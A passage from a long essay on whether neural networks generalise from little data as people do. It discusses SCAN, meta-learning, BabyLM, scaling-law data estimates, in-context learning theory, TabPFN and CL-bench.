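But the training data were ambiguous, like Marcus's even numbers. They also fit a rule that makes an exception of "jump", the only verb that never appeared in a longer command. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) notes that it would not be irrational to conclude that "jump twice" is not a valid command. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) likewise argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni had acknowledged that a network might lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so they tried adding the extra commands.

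This defence is less convincing for another of their tests. The networks trained on all commands that required up to 22 actions, which included every verb in many combinations, and then had to carry out commands that required 24 to 48 actions. The best version got 20.8% right, mostly the shortest ones.

### Practice at combining words

Meta-learning solved the "jump" problem too. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a transformer with 1.4 million weights on 100,000 exercises, each in its own small, randomly generated language. In every language, four words stood for one symbol each, and three other words repeated or rearranged the symbols of their neighbours. The network received 14 commands with their answers, followed by new commands to carry out. Because the words' meanings changed with each exercise, memorising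 them didn't help. The network had to infer them from the 14 examples and then combine them.

Lake and Baroni tested a network on a language kept out of its training, and taught the same language to 25 people. "Dax" meant a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. Other words acted as functions, so "dax fep" meant red, red, red; "wif blicket dax" meant green, red, green; and "dax kiki lug" meant blue, red. Harder commands combined these functions, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" meant blue, green, red, green. People gave the right answer 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4%. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, people were right 72.5% of the time and the network 77.8%.

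The network's scores are so close to people's partly because Lake and Baroni mixed typical human errors into its training answers, at about the rate people made them. The best of their ten networks got every command right when it always gave its most probable answer, which is more telling than the close scores.

They also measured people's priors directly by asking 29 people to guess the answers to seven commands without any examples, so any answer would have fitted the evidence. Seventeen people used one circle for each word, in the order of the words, with a different colour for each new word. A network trained on some people's guesses predicted other people's guesses better than the rival models did, including a symbolic program with these three preferences written into it. A network can therefore learn human priors from examples of what people do.

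For SCAN, Lake and Baroni created training exercises by swapping the meanings of words. An ordinary transformer got 99.27% of the "jump" commands wrong, and one trained on these exercises got 0.22% wrong. The original data had not settled whether one verb can take the place of another, and the swaps in effect gave the network evidence that it can.

The method had an error rate of 100% on SCAN commands that required longer sequences of actions than those in training, and on three types of new sentence structure in a second benchmark, COGS. Lake and Baroni concluded that meta-learning works when a new exercise resembles the practice exercises, even if it contains unfamiliar items, but that it does not by itself enable a standard network to handle other kinds of exercise. Marcus's complaint that networks cannot extrapolate therefore still holds for unfamiliar kinds of exercise, though no longer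 for every unfamiliar combination of words.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network can also make excellent predictions without learning the law that produced its data. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict their paths. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. Under this law, the force between two bodies is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

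Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the positions of planets in 10 million simulated sequences. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, reasoning that a network that had learned Newton's law should need only a few examples. Its force predictions were poor. The researchers used a program that fits formulas to data to find the law of gravity implied by these predictions. The program found a different law for each of five groups of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. In one, the force did not depend on distance. When the researchers gave a simpler learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered the correct law from its predictions every time.

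Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks trained on 20 million games usually predicted legal moves. But when the researchers had a network reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the right one. The network had originally been trained only to predict moves, and the two boards were equivalent for that purpose.

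Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with the planets to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 strips and given each strip its own random starting code, so the network had to learn which strips were neighbours. In a simplified version of the experiment, Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. They then varied how many earlier positions the network could use.

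With 100 earlier positions, the shape of the ellipse could be read almost perfectly from the network's internal activity, and the force less well. With only two, it was the other way round. Two recent positions are enough to calculate the next one using Newton's law, so this restriction pushed the network towards calculating forces. It also made the long-range predictions less accurate. Training for better predictions would therefore have favoured Kepler's method over Newton's.

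Liu and colleagues show that a fairly general restriction can lead an ordinary transformer towards the right physical quantity, although they chose the restriction knowing the form of Newton's law. Their method does not show that the network uses the force when it learns a new task, which Vafa and colleagues had tested.

### People and networks on the same trials

Most comparisons of networks and people give the networks far more practice. *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 207 small networks the same 240 trials, in the same order, as one of 207 people. The task was to sort eight imaginary bugs into good and bad, with feedback after every trial. One feature, such as the shape of the wings, gave the right answer for six of the bugs, and the other two were exceptions. The table shows how many people and networks had mastered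 both the rule and the exceptions by the final test.

| When the exceptions appeared | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| None at first, half of the trials by the end | 65.3% | 51.4% |
| A quarter of the trials throughout | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Half of the trials at first, none by the end | 19.4% | 29.2% |

When the exceptions appeared throughout, both people and networks tended to learn the simple rule first and apply it to every bug, so early on they did worse than chance on the exceptions.

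Rubruck and colleagues chose the networks' learning rate, noise and rate of random lapses to match the human results, so the results don't show that networks learn as fast as people. The networks also received the three features as three numbers, while people had to pick them out of a picture. The effect of trial order is more robust, since introducing the exceptions gradually helped the networks in 34 of 35 combinations of settings. The effect also appeared in a second experiment with 1,027 people, for which Rubruck and colleagues kept the main network settings from the first. Both people and networks gained more from the gradual order after practising a rule based on one feature than after practising a rule based on two.

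Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, gave children and a convolutional network the same small number of labels and found that the two had very different priors. They tested 24 children aged five to seven and trained the network 20 times from different random starts. Each learner saw six pairs of made-up objects, with one, three or all six pairs labelled with names such as "modi", and then had to recognise new members of the category. With one labelled pair and objects that were easy to compare, the children recognised every new member when the category was based on shape, but only 69% when it was based on size. The network scored 53% on shape and 91% on size. Shape is usually a better guide than size to what an object is called, so the children's prior is probably more useful outside the experiment.

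The network had two advantages over the children. It went through its training data 200 times, while the children saw each pair for six seconds. For pairs without names, the program also indicated whether the two objects belonged to the same category, while the children heard only "Look at these!" Even so, the network needed all six labels to reach 80% on shape, which is a real shortfall in learning from scratch.

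### Whether the failures carry over to pretrained networks

These experiments show that a network can fit its training data without generalising as a person would. The meta-learning results show that standard networks can sometimes generalise that way. These findings don't establish a limit for large pretrained networks, which bring priors from earlier training to any new task.

Pretraining can make a large difference to whether a network learns to judge if two shapes are the same or different. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained networks from random weights on 6,400 pictures of paired squiggles. These networks did no better than chance on new squiggles. The researchers then trained a transformer on the same pictures, after it had already learned to match a large collection of images with their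 captions. It averaged 97.8% correct on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects, none of which appeared in its same-different training.

The choice of training examples still mattered. When Tartaglini and colleagues trained the same pretrained network on pairs of photographs instead, it scored 50% on squiggles, no better than guessing. Two identical photographs match in colour, texture and shape, so the examples did not show which of these counted. The researchers found that such networks tend to compare colour or texture, which squiggles lack.

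## How much data people and networks need

Pretraining helped networks with same-different puzzles, but it takes far more data than any person gets. Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, that comes to 210 million words by the age of 18, which he rounds to 200 million tokens. Tokens are the words or pieces of words that developers use to measure training data. Patel estimates that frontier models, the most capable general models at a given date, train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

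| Training tokens | Multiple of a person's 200 million |
|---|---|
| 15 trillion | 75,000 |
| 100 trillion | 500,000 |
| 200 trillion | 1,000,000 |

Patel's figure of "close to a million fold", from June 2026, is therefore in the upper part of his own range. Older models trained on less text. Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, trained on 1.4 trillion words, over 10,000 for every word a 13-year-old has heard, according to the organisers of the BabyLM competition. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* (2025) says a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At 11.7 million words a year, that is about 1.1 trillion words.

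These ratios compare how much text people and networks take in, which may differ from how much they need for the same skill. Frontier models can write in dozens of languages and answer questions on most academic subjects, which no 18-year-old can do. A better test is to give a network only as much text as a child gets and see what it learns.

### Networks on a child's word budget

In the BabyLM challenge, held every year since 2023, researchers train language models on roughly as many words as a child hears. Children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025). The organisers rounded this up to a limit of 100 million words and added a division limited to 10 million, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years. In the first round, about 56% of the text they supplied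 was transcribed or scripted speech, mostly film subtitles. Only 5% was speech to children, because researchers have transcribed fewer than 10 million words of it.

The best entries have mostly changed the network's structure or its training task. The 2023 winner was trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, rather than to predict the next word, and each of its layers could draw on the output of every earlier layer. It did better on the competition's tests than Llama 2, which had been trained on trillions of words. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, was trained on both kinds of prediction. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the 2025 winners focused on hiding the words that were hardest for the network to predict. Many entrants have tried training the network on easier text first, but this has seldom helped.

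BLiMP, a common test of grammar, uses pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". The network gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that GPT-BERT scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score about 90%, or 96% when researchers pool their answers. Some BabyLM entries do about as well on this test as a Llama model with 70 billion weights. A network can therefore approach human performance on basic grammar with a child's amount of text, and the trillions of extra words used to train larger models must mainly help with other things.

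Networks do much worse on grammar that everyday speech leaves ambiguous. Suppose a child hears "The dog is hungry" and "Is the dog hungry?" The child could form the question by moving either the first "is" or the "is" of the main clause to the front. These two rules give different results for "The dog that is barking is hungry", where the first produces "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children settle on the second rule, but networks that Yedetore and colleagues trained on transcripts of conversations with children did not. In another study that Bazin and colleagues review, networks did barely better than chance on questions, and training on 50 million words helped no more than training on 10 million. Bazin and colleagues estimate that children have adult-like grammar by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. Warstadt and colleagues' yearly figures imply 10 to 35 million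 words by that age.

Wilcox and colleagues (2025), who organised the first round, conclude from these results that a network can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized amount of text, though not yet in a psychologically plausible way. Bazin and colleagues reply that the results neither refute nor prove the theory that children are born with knowledge of grammar. They also point out that networks usually read the same text several times. Ten passes through 100 million words make a billion words of reading. The first two rounds did not limit repetition, but since 2025 the organisers have allowed at most ten passes.

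Networks in the newest round learned some things much better than others. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) recorded the public ranking for the 10-million-word division on 8 September 2026. The highest overall score was 42.25, which is an average of nine measures, including how well a network predicts people's reading times, and not a percentage of language understood. Among ten leading entries, scores on BLiMP ranged from 67% to 73%. Their scores ranged from 17% to 29% on a test of keeping track of objects as they move between boxes, where guessing among the five answers would give 20%. On everyday physical knowledge they ranged from 36% to 41%, where guessing would give 37.5%. At the time of *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), the best score for basic knowledge of the world in the 100-million-word division was 59.5%, where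 guessing would give 50%.

Qiushi Engine, an AI research system at Zhejiang University, designed the top model in the smaller division. Yang and colleagues illustrate the idea behind it with a passage in which someone moves a key from a drawer to a box. A network may guess a missing word from the words around it, or from the usual association between keys and drawers, without using the earlier sentence about the move. Qiushi Engine therefore hid more of the nearby clues during training. This and related changes raised the overall score by 0.23 points over Qiushi Engine's previous model.

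In-context learning also seems to require more than a small amount of ordinary text. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing the 2025 models with prompts, but found that robust in-context learning did not emerge from so little data. They cite research in which the necessary mechanisms appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Yet the networks that Wang and colleagues trained on 5.8 million tokens did learn new words from a few sentences, after extensive training on that specific task.

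### Learning from one child's recordings

Film subtitles and encyclopedia articles differ greatly from a child's experience, so some researchers have trained networks on recordings of real children. Scientific American describes a network that learned from 61 hours of video and transcribed speech, recorded by a camera that a boy named Sam sometimes wore on his head between the ages of six and 25 months. If Sam was awake for 12 hours a day, the recordings covered less than 1% of his waking life in that period. The network learned to match words with what Sam was seeing when he heard them. According to Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words*, it later picked the right picture for a word from four options 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

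In Science News' *How do babies learn words?*, the psycholinguist Evan Kidd says the result suggests that infants may not need many specialised inborn mechanisms. However, the result covers only nouns such as "ball" and "car". The network also had help from the transcripts, which showed where each word began and ended, and from Sam, who had already decided what to look at.

A group led by Uri Hasson at Princeton University used sound recordings instead of transcripts. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (2026) recorded 17 infants in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day, over a median of 944 days. In a later study, which Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026) describes in the Russian science magazine N + 1, the group trained a separate network for each of eight children on the speech around that child. The networks started with no knowledge of language. They received the sound in 20-millisecond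 slices, day by day in the original order, and learned to predict what came next. After each day's recordings, the group replayed them to the networks to imitate how sleep strengthens memories.

The networks needed about a year of recordings to recognise the sounds of English. They then learned several thousand words at almost the same pace as children. Networks that received only some of the recordings learned far fewer words. Those trained without the nightly repetition also did poorly, even when they had received plenty of recordings during the day.

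This is strong evidence that a network can learn from scratch to recognise words from the speech one child hears. But the networks received only sound, so they could not connect the word "ball" with the object. The match in pace contrasts with Frank's finding that children, but not language models, become more efficient at learning words as they go.

### The senses and the child's own choices

Children also see, touch and smell the world, so counting only the words they hear may exaggerate the difference. Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, including sensory information. If the figure is 100 billion, a model trained on 100 trillion tokens has had 1,000 times as much data as a person, rather than 500,000 times.

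Patel replies that people who are born blind or deaf miss much of this information and are just as intelligent. Deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading also take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. Vision supplies most of the raw data that reaches the brain, so the intelligence of blind people is good evidence that the volume of data does not explain human learning. But blind people can hear and touch things, so people may still need some contact with the physical world to learn what words mean.

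Training on pictures as well as text has not yet made small language models learn better. None of the 2024 BabyLM entries that used pictures beat the organisers' models. The only such entry in 2025 scored 49.0 on language tasks, while the organisers' two models scored 54.7 and 55.8.

Children also choose much of what they learn. They look at what interests them, ask questions and get corrections. BabyLM tried something similar in 2025 by using a larger language model as a teacher. In the best entry, a small network completed stories and the teacher scored them for coherence, readability and creativity. Training then made high-scoring completions more likely. This network got 54.4 on language tasks, below the 58.4 of the best competition entry trained only on text, and well below GPT-BERT's 63.0. A score for a story is much less informative than a parent's answer to a question, so the experiment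 is a weak test of active learning. Bazin and colleagues report better results from using the network's progress to choose which text to train it on next.

### What evolution could have supplied

Another objection is that evolution has already done most of a person's training. Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold the result. It has about 3 billion letters, only 1–2% of which code for proteins. He counts the whole genome as 3 gigabytes, but each letter has four possible values and so takes two bits, which makes the total about 750 megabytes. The weights of frontier models take up terabytes. Patel thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning and good loss functions, the measures of error that learning is meant to reduce.

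The genome is too small to hold a detailed store of inherited knowledge, but even a very short prior can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. In the earlier calculation for strings of 20 binary digits, a restriction that fits in one sentence cut the number of examples that suffice from about 7.3 million to 67. Similarly, an inherited tendency to see the world as made of lasting objects, or to attend to faces, might take up little space in the genome and save years of learning.

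Lee and colleagues tested a prior of this kind on language models in 2026. Before showing a network any text, they trained it on 160 million tokens of changing grid patterns. A different random rule produced each pattern, so the network had to work out the rule from what it had seen. It then learned from ordinary text about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a network that started from scratch. Starting with ten times as many tokens of web text helped less. The gain is small next to a ratio of 75,000, but it came from patterns that a short program can generate without knowledge of the world.

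Patel also argues that inherited knowledge cannot explain why networks need so much data for each additional skill after pretraining. He points out that AI companies hire hundreds of experts to write examples of a single skill, while an educated person does not need a hundred teachers to learn a new programming language. During training, a network may also attempt one problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might attempt it once or twice. An educated person is a better comparison than a newborn child because a pretrained network also starts with a broad education. However, this comparison covers only what a network stores in its weights, and networks can also learn from explanations in a prompt.

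### Familiar objects in video games

People learn new video games quickly partly because the games look familiar. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues removed different clues from a simple game with platforms, ladders, spikes and keys to see how much each had helped. One version replaced the objects with plain blocks. Others used background textures that made it hard to tell which surfaces a player could stand on, made things with the same function look different, or turned the whole game on its side.

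Individual changes made people considerably slower. When Dubey and colleagues hid the main clues about objects all at once, people took more than 20 minutes to finish, up from under two. They explored almost at random, and many said they had to memorise moves. The researchers also tested a learning program on a smaller game of the same type. Removing the objects' meanings hardly affected the program, because it started without the information that spikes are dangerous or that keys open doors. It slowed down when similar things no longer looked alike.

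So in this game, knowledge of familiar objects made people at least ten times as fast. The full effect of their priors is probably larger, since even in the hardest version players still understood space, cause and effect, and object permanence.

In 2021, Tsividis and colleagues built general knowledge about objects, physics, other agents and goals into a program, which then learned new Atari-style games almost as efficiently as people. This supports the importance of prior knowledge, but the program was not a neural network, so the result doesn't show whether a network could acquire such knowledge.

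Neural networks have also become much faster at learning such games without this built-in knowledge. The network that Lake and colleagues criticised had played Frostbite for about 924 hours. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) describes a network that trains on about two hours of play per Atari game. It learns to predict the results of its actions, simulates possible moves before choosing one, and reuses its past play for further training. Its median score across the games was 1.29 times the human reference score.

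The network still does badly in some games where rewards are rare and take long exploration to find. Knowing that a key opens a door should help most in such games. The network also uses far more computation for each minute of real play. But the Frostbite comparison shows that a change in training method can greatly reduce the experience a network needs, and that early failures of this kind were a poor guide to what later networks could do.

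### Would a larger network need less data?

The human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Patel puts current frontier models at roughly 5 trillion weights. If a synapse does about the same job as a weight, the brain is 20 times as large. Larger networks do learn more from each token, but Patel estimates that even infinite size would cut the data needed only about tenfold. His estimate is based on the scaling-law formula, error = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ, where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other terms are constants.

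Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained Chinchilla, estimated in 2022 that a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The amount of calculation in training is roughly proportional to N × D, the number of weights times the number of tokens. The saving from an infinitely large network follows in four steps:

1. For a fixed amount of calculation, the error is lowest when a small increase in N gains exactly as much as the matching decrease in D loses. This happens when a × A/Nᵃ = b × B/Dᵇ.
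2. The error due to limited size, A/Nᵃ, is then b/a, or about 0.82, times the error due to limited data, B/Dᵇ. Together they come to 1.82 times B/Dᵇ.
3. An infinitely large network has no error due to limited size. It can therefore let its error due to limited data grow by a factor of 1.82 and still match the original network.
4. Since that error is proportional to 1/Dᵇ, the network can manage with (1 + b/a)^(1/b) = 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5, times less data.

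A network 20 times as large, like the brain in Patel's comparison, would need about 4.5 times less data. The result does not depend much on the exact constants. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the fit in 2024, and with their values an infinitely large network would need about 7 times less data.

The figure of 8.5 applies to networks that split their computation optimally between size and data. Developers often train smaller networks for much longer because these are cheaper to run. For a network with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, Hoffmann and colleagues' constants imply that the data needed could fall by a factor of about 55. With that reduction, the network would still need more than 1,000 times as much text as a person gets.

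The calculation therefore supports premise 3 as far as size is concerned. But Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to one family of transformers, trained with standard settings on mostly unrepeated text. Repeating the text, using other architectures or training in other ways could change the constants or make the formula a poor fit.

### Getting more from the same text

The simplest way to train a model with less data is to repeat the data. Language models learn almost as much from four passes over a text as from four times as much new text, but further repetition helps less and less.

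Rewriting can also help networks learn more from limited text. *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (2025) describes a method that finds pairs of related documents in the training text and trains a network to write one when given the other. The network then writes new documents on the same subjects from other angles, which are added to the training data. With networks of 3 and 6 billion weights, the method gave up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much distinct text would have given.

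These savings are far smaller than the gap between the amounts of data people and frontier models use. If the fourfold saving from repetition were combined with the 8.5-fold saving from infinite size, a network that now needs 15 trillion tokens would still need about 440 billion, some 2,200 times what a person gets. But most of these methods use more computing power per token, so developers had little reason to look for larger savings while new text was plentiful. Progress so far may therefore be a poor guide to how little data networks could need.

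## Learning from examples in the prompt

Once pretraining is over, a language model can pick up some new tasks from a handful of examples without any change to its weights. Suppose a user types these four lines and leaves the last one for the model to finish:

- tiger → regit 5
- moon → noom 4
- cup → puc 3
- planet →

The invented rule is to write the word backwards and add the number of letters, so the answer is "tenalp 6". The model has to treat the first three lines as examples of one task, identify the reversal and work out where the numbers come from. The examples are also ambiguous. The numbers fall by one from line to line, so "tenalp 2" fits them equally well. Answering 6 relies on a prior that each line is independent of the others.

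### GPT-3 and the few-shot prompt

Before 2020, getting a language model to do a new task well usually required fine-tuning, which is further training on thousands of examples of that task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights that could often do new tasks well without fine-tuning. They gave it an instruction with no examples (zero-shot), one example (one-shot), or as many as would fit in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 (few-shot). The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four of their tests.

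| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| Removing symbols inserted between the letters of a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Unscrambling a word whose first and last two letters are in place | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Recovering a word written backwards | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Examples made little difference to the trivia score, because the facts had to come from pretraining, but they helped greatly with the second task, in which the model had to turn "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" into "succession". GPT-3 could rarely do this from the instruction alone, and such strings are unlikely to be common on the web, so Brown and colleagues concluded that it seemed to learn the task from the prompt. It never learned to read words backwards, even from 100 examples. One likely reason is that GPT-3 received its text in pieces averaging about 0.7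 of a word, which hides the individual letters.

Memorised answers cannot explain much of GPT-3's success at addition. The model got 80% of three-digit additions right when given examples in the prompt, but a search of its training data found only 17 of the 2,000 test problems. Its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was calculating.

GPT-3 could also use an invented word such as "Gigamuru" in a sentence after being given a single definition. Two years earlier, Marcus had used the invented word "schmister" to argue that deep learning could not learn from a definition, but this criticism no longer held.

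### Working out which task it is

GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next word, yet it can learn from examples in its prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) explains why that training may be enough. Different kinds of text follow different patterns. A biography, for example, often gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A network that works out from the first sentences what kind of text it is reading will predict the rest better, so training favours this skill. The network can use the same skill on a prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the words "Marie Curie was" should lead to "Polish", because the examples show that a nationality comes next.

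In symbols, the ideal prediction is an average over all the hidden tasks that could have produced the prompt:

P(next word | prompt) = Σ P(next word | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

The last factor follows Bayes' rule, with pretraining supplying the prior. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the odds start at 9 to 1 against the "nationality" task, and that each example is ten times as likely under this task as under the alternatives. Two examples multiply the odds by 100, which makes them about 11 to 1 in favour. Four examples make them about 1,100 to 1.

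Xie and colleagues proved that in a simplified setting the probability of every wrong task shrinks towards zero in this way as examples accumulate. One condition is that the tasks differ clearly enough to outweigh the oddness of the prompt, since ordinary text does not jump from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi's. They also trained small networks on artificial text with hidden tasks of this kind. Transformers and recurrent networks both learned from examples in the prompt, and the hidden tasks were crucial to this ability. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large language models.

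The proof also assumes that the task in the prompt is one of the tasks underlying the training text. If in-context learning were only a choice among known tasks, the critics could make a strong case that the network learned each task from plentiful data and used the examples only to identify which one applied.

### Known tasks and new ones

Researchers can test this reply by training a network from scratch on tasks they have generated themselves. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, used a simple task in which each input is a list of 20 numbers, and the answer is the sum of those numbers after each is multiplied by its own hidden multiplier. Every training prompt had a new random set of multipliers. The network was given a series of inputs with their answers and had to predict the answer to the next input.

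Twenty examples are enough to calculate 20 unknown multipliers exactly. On the scale that Garg and colleagues used, always answering zero gives an average error of 1. Their transformer, which had 9.5 million weights, reached 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Its training included 32 million sets of multipliers, but recalling even the closest of these would have given an error of about 0.2. When the researchers restricted training to 10,000 sets, recalling the closest would have given an error of about 0.5, but the network did about as well as before. So it had learned a method for solving such problems.

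The network also handled ambiguous data sensibly. After ten examples, infinitely many sets of multipliers still fit. The best policy is then to use what the examples determine and assume nothing about the rest, and the network's predictions came close to those this policy would give. They also stayed reasonably accurate when the researchers added noise to the answers in the prompt, even though the training data had no such noise.

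Nearly every training task in this experiment was new, but real training text contains a limited number of tasks. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) therefore varied the number of distinct tasks while keeping the total number of training prompts at 128 million. It used a similar problem with eight multipliers and some noise.

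With up to about 64 distinct tasks, the network behaved as the critics would predict. It worked out which of the known tasks best matched the examples and did poorly on new tasks. It moved away from this behaviour as the number of tasks rose. The effect of more practice on the same tasks changed at a threshold somewhere between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). With fewer tasks, more practice made the network rely more on recall, while with more tasks it brought the network closer to the best general method, which works for any set of multipliers.

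The second result is surprising because the network would have had a slightly lower training error if it had recalled the training tasks. A perfect Bayesian learner whose prior contained only those tasks would assign zero probability to any other, but the network went beyond that prior. A bias towards simplicity, like the one Mingard and colleagues measured, would explain this, since one general method is simpler than a list of 30,000 tasks. That explanation also fits the finding that a penalty on large weights lowered the threshold, while adding layers or widening the network, which gives it more room for a list, raised it.

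So when their training was varied enough, these networks did more than use the examples to select a task from it. But every task in both experiments was linear, and training only on linear tasks gives a network no basis for inferring any other kind.

### A network built for small tables

TabPFN, a transformer for making predictions from tables, applies the same idea to practical problems. A hospital may have a table of a few hundred patients, with a row for each patient, columns for age and test results, and a last column that records whether the illness came back. The aim is to fill in the last column for new patients. For decades the usual choice was gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It learns every table from scratch. TabPFN learns how to learn from tables beforehand:

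1. A program invents a random causal model, which lays down which quantities affect which others and how.
2. The program generates a table from this model and hides some of the entries in one column.
3. The network predicts the hidden entries from the rest of the table, and training adjusts its weights.
4. After a great many invented tables, the weights stay fixed. A user supplies a real table with some answers missing, and the network predicts them directly.

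The real table serves as the examples in a prompt, and the program that generates causal models supplies the prior. Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* in January 2025 that the second version worked on tables of up to 10,000 rows. On classification problems, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest conventional methods did after four hours of tuning.

The newest version has 220 million weights and handles up to a million rows and 6,000 columns, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026), a report by its developer, Prior Labs. On TabArena, a collection of 51 tables, it won 96% of comparisons with the best method that had no such pretraining.

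Another collection, BeyondArena, includes harder cases, such as predicting for a hospital that is missing from the examples, or for a later period. Earlier networks of this type had fallen behind tuned conventional methods there. TabPFN-3.5 came first overall, but tuned networks trained from scratch on each table still did better on new groups, later periods and very large tables. Prior Labs found that TabPFN-3.5 matched the best rivals on new groups and later periods when tables had up to 100,000 rows. Its remaining disadvantage is therefore mostly on large tables, where a good prior matters least because there is more data to learn from.

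Other researchers have used the method. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) lists applications such as predicting blood levels of the antibiotic vancomycin. In *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026), TabPFN predicted the properties of these materials, which include explosives, in a fraction of the time needed to tune and fit a standard tree program.

TabPFN is the clearest counterexample to the claim that neural networks are unsuited to small data. Its background knowledge comes from a program written by people who had to know roughly what real tables are like. The network uses that knowledge to make fast, accurate predictions. But it makes only one kind of inference, and even a few hundred rows is far more than the three or four examples from which a person may learn a word.

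### One grammar book

Learning a language is a harder test, because the material includes explanations as well as examples. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues gave language models several hundred pages of reference material on Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web, and then had them translate sentences. The best model scored 44.7 out of 100 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, on a measure of how closely the letters of a translation match those of a correct one. A person who had studied the same material scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could take in the whole grammar book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

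Aycock and colleagues then separated the book's explanations from its parallel sentences, which are Kalamang sentences with their translations. Almost all of the benefit came from the parallel sentences, although the earlier result had looked like learning a language from a textbook. They also got comparable results by fine-tuning a small translation network on parallel sentences alone.

The follow-up weakens the claim that these models could read a grammar rule and apply it, as a student does. The evidence that they can learn from few examples still stands, since one book contains very few parallel sentences by machine translation standards. The models are old, and later ones may make better use of explanations.

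### New knowledge in a long prompt

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether models can learn and apply many kinds of unfamiliar material. Experts wrote 500 long passages, including the laws of an invented country, the manual for a fictional drone system and records of experiments. They then set 1,899 tasks based on these passages. Without the passages, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, so it could not have relied on what it already knew.

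With the passages, GPT-5.1 scored highest of the ten models, solving 23.7%, and the average was 17.2%. LLM Stats' *CL-bench* page lists one more model, MiniMax M3, at 20.5%. All ten models date from 2025, so these figures are weak evidence about the best models at the end of 2026.

The scoring is also strict. Each task has a checklist with an average of 16.6 points, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them. A model that met each point 92% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 24% of such checklists. GPT-5.1's score is therefore consistent with getting most of the details right most of the time. In one task, a user asked for an urgent drone delivery using a command that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused the command but failed the task because it left out the compulsory airspace request and the drone's number.

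Much of CL-bench tests careful use of stated information more than inference from sparse data. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) found that the tasks or passages stated about 72% of the requirements outright. Twelve methods for retrieving, reorganising or checking the information helped only a little, so difficulty in finding it does not seem to be the main cause of failure. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 had overlooked something in the passage in 55% of its failures and misapplied something in 62%; many answers did both.

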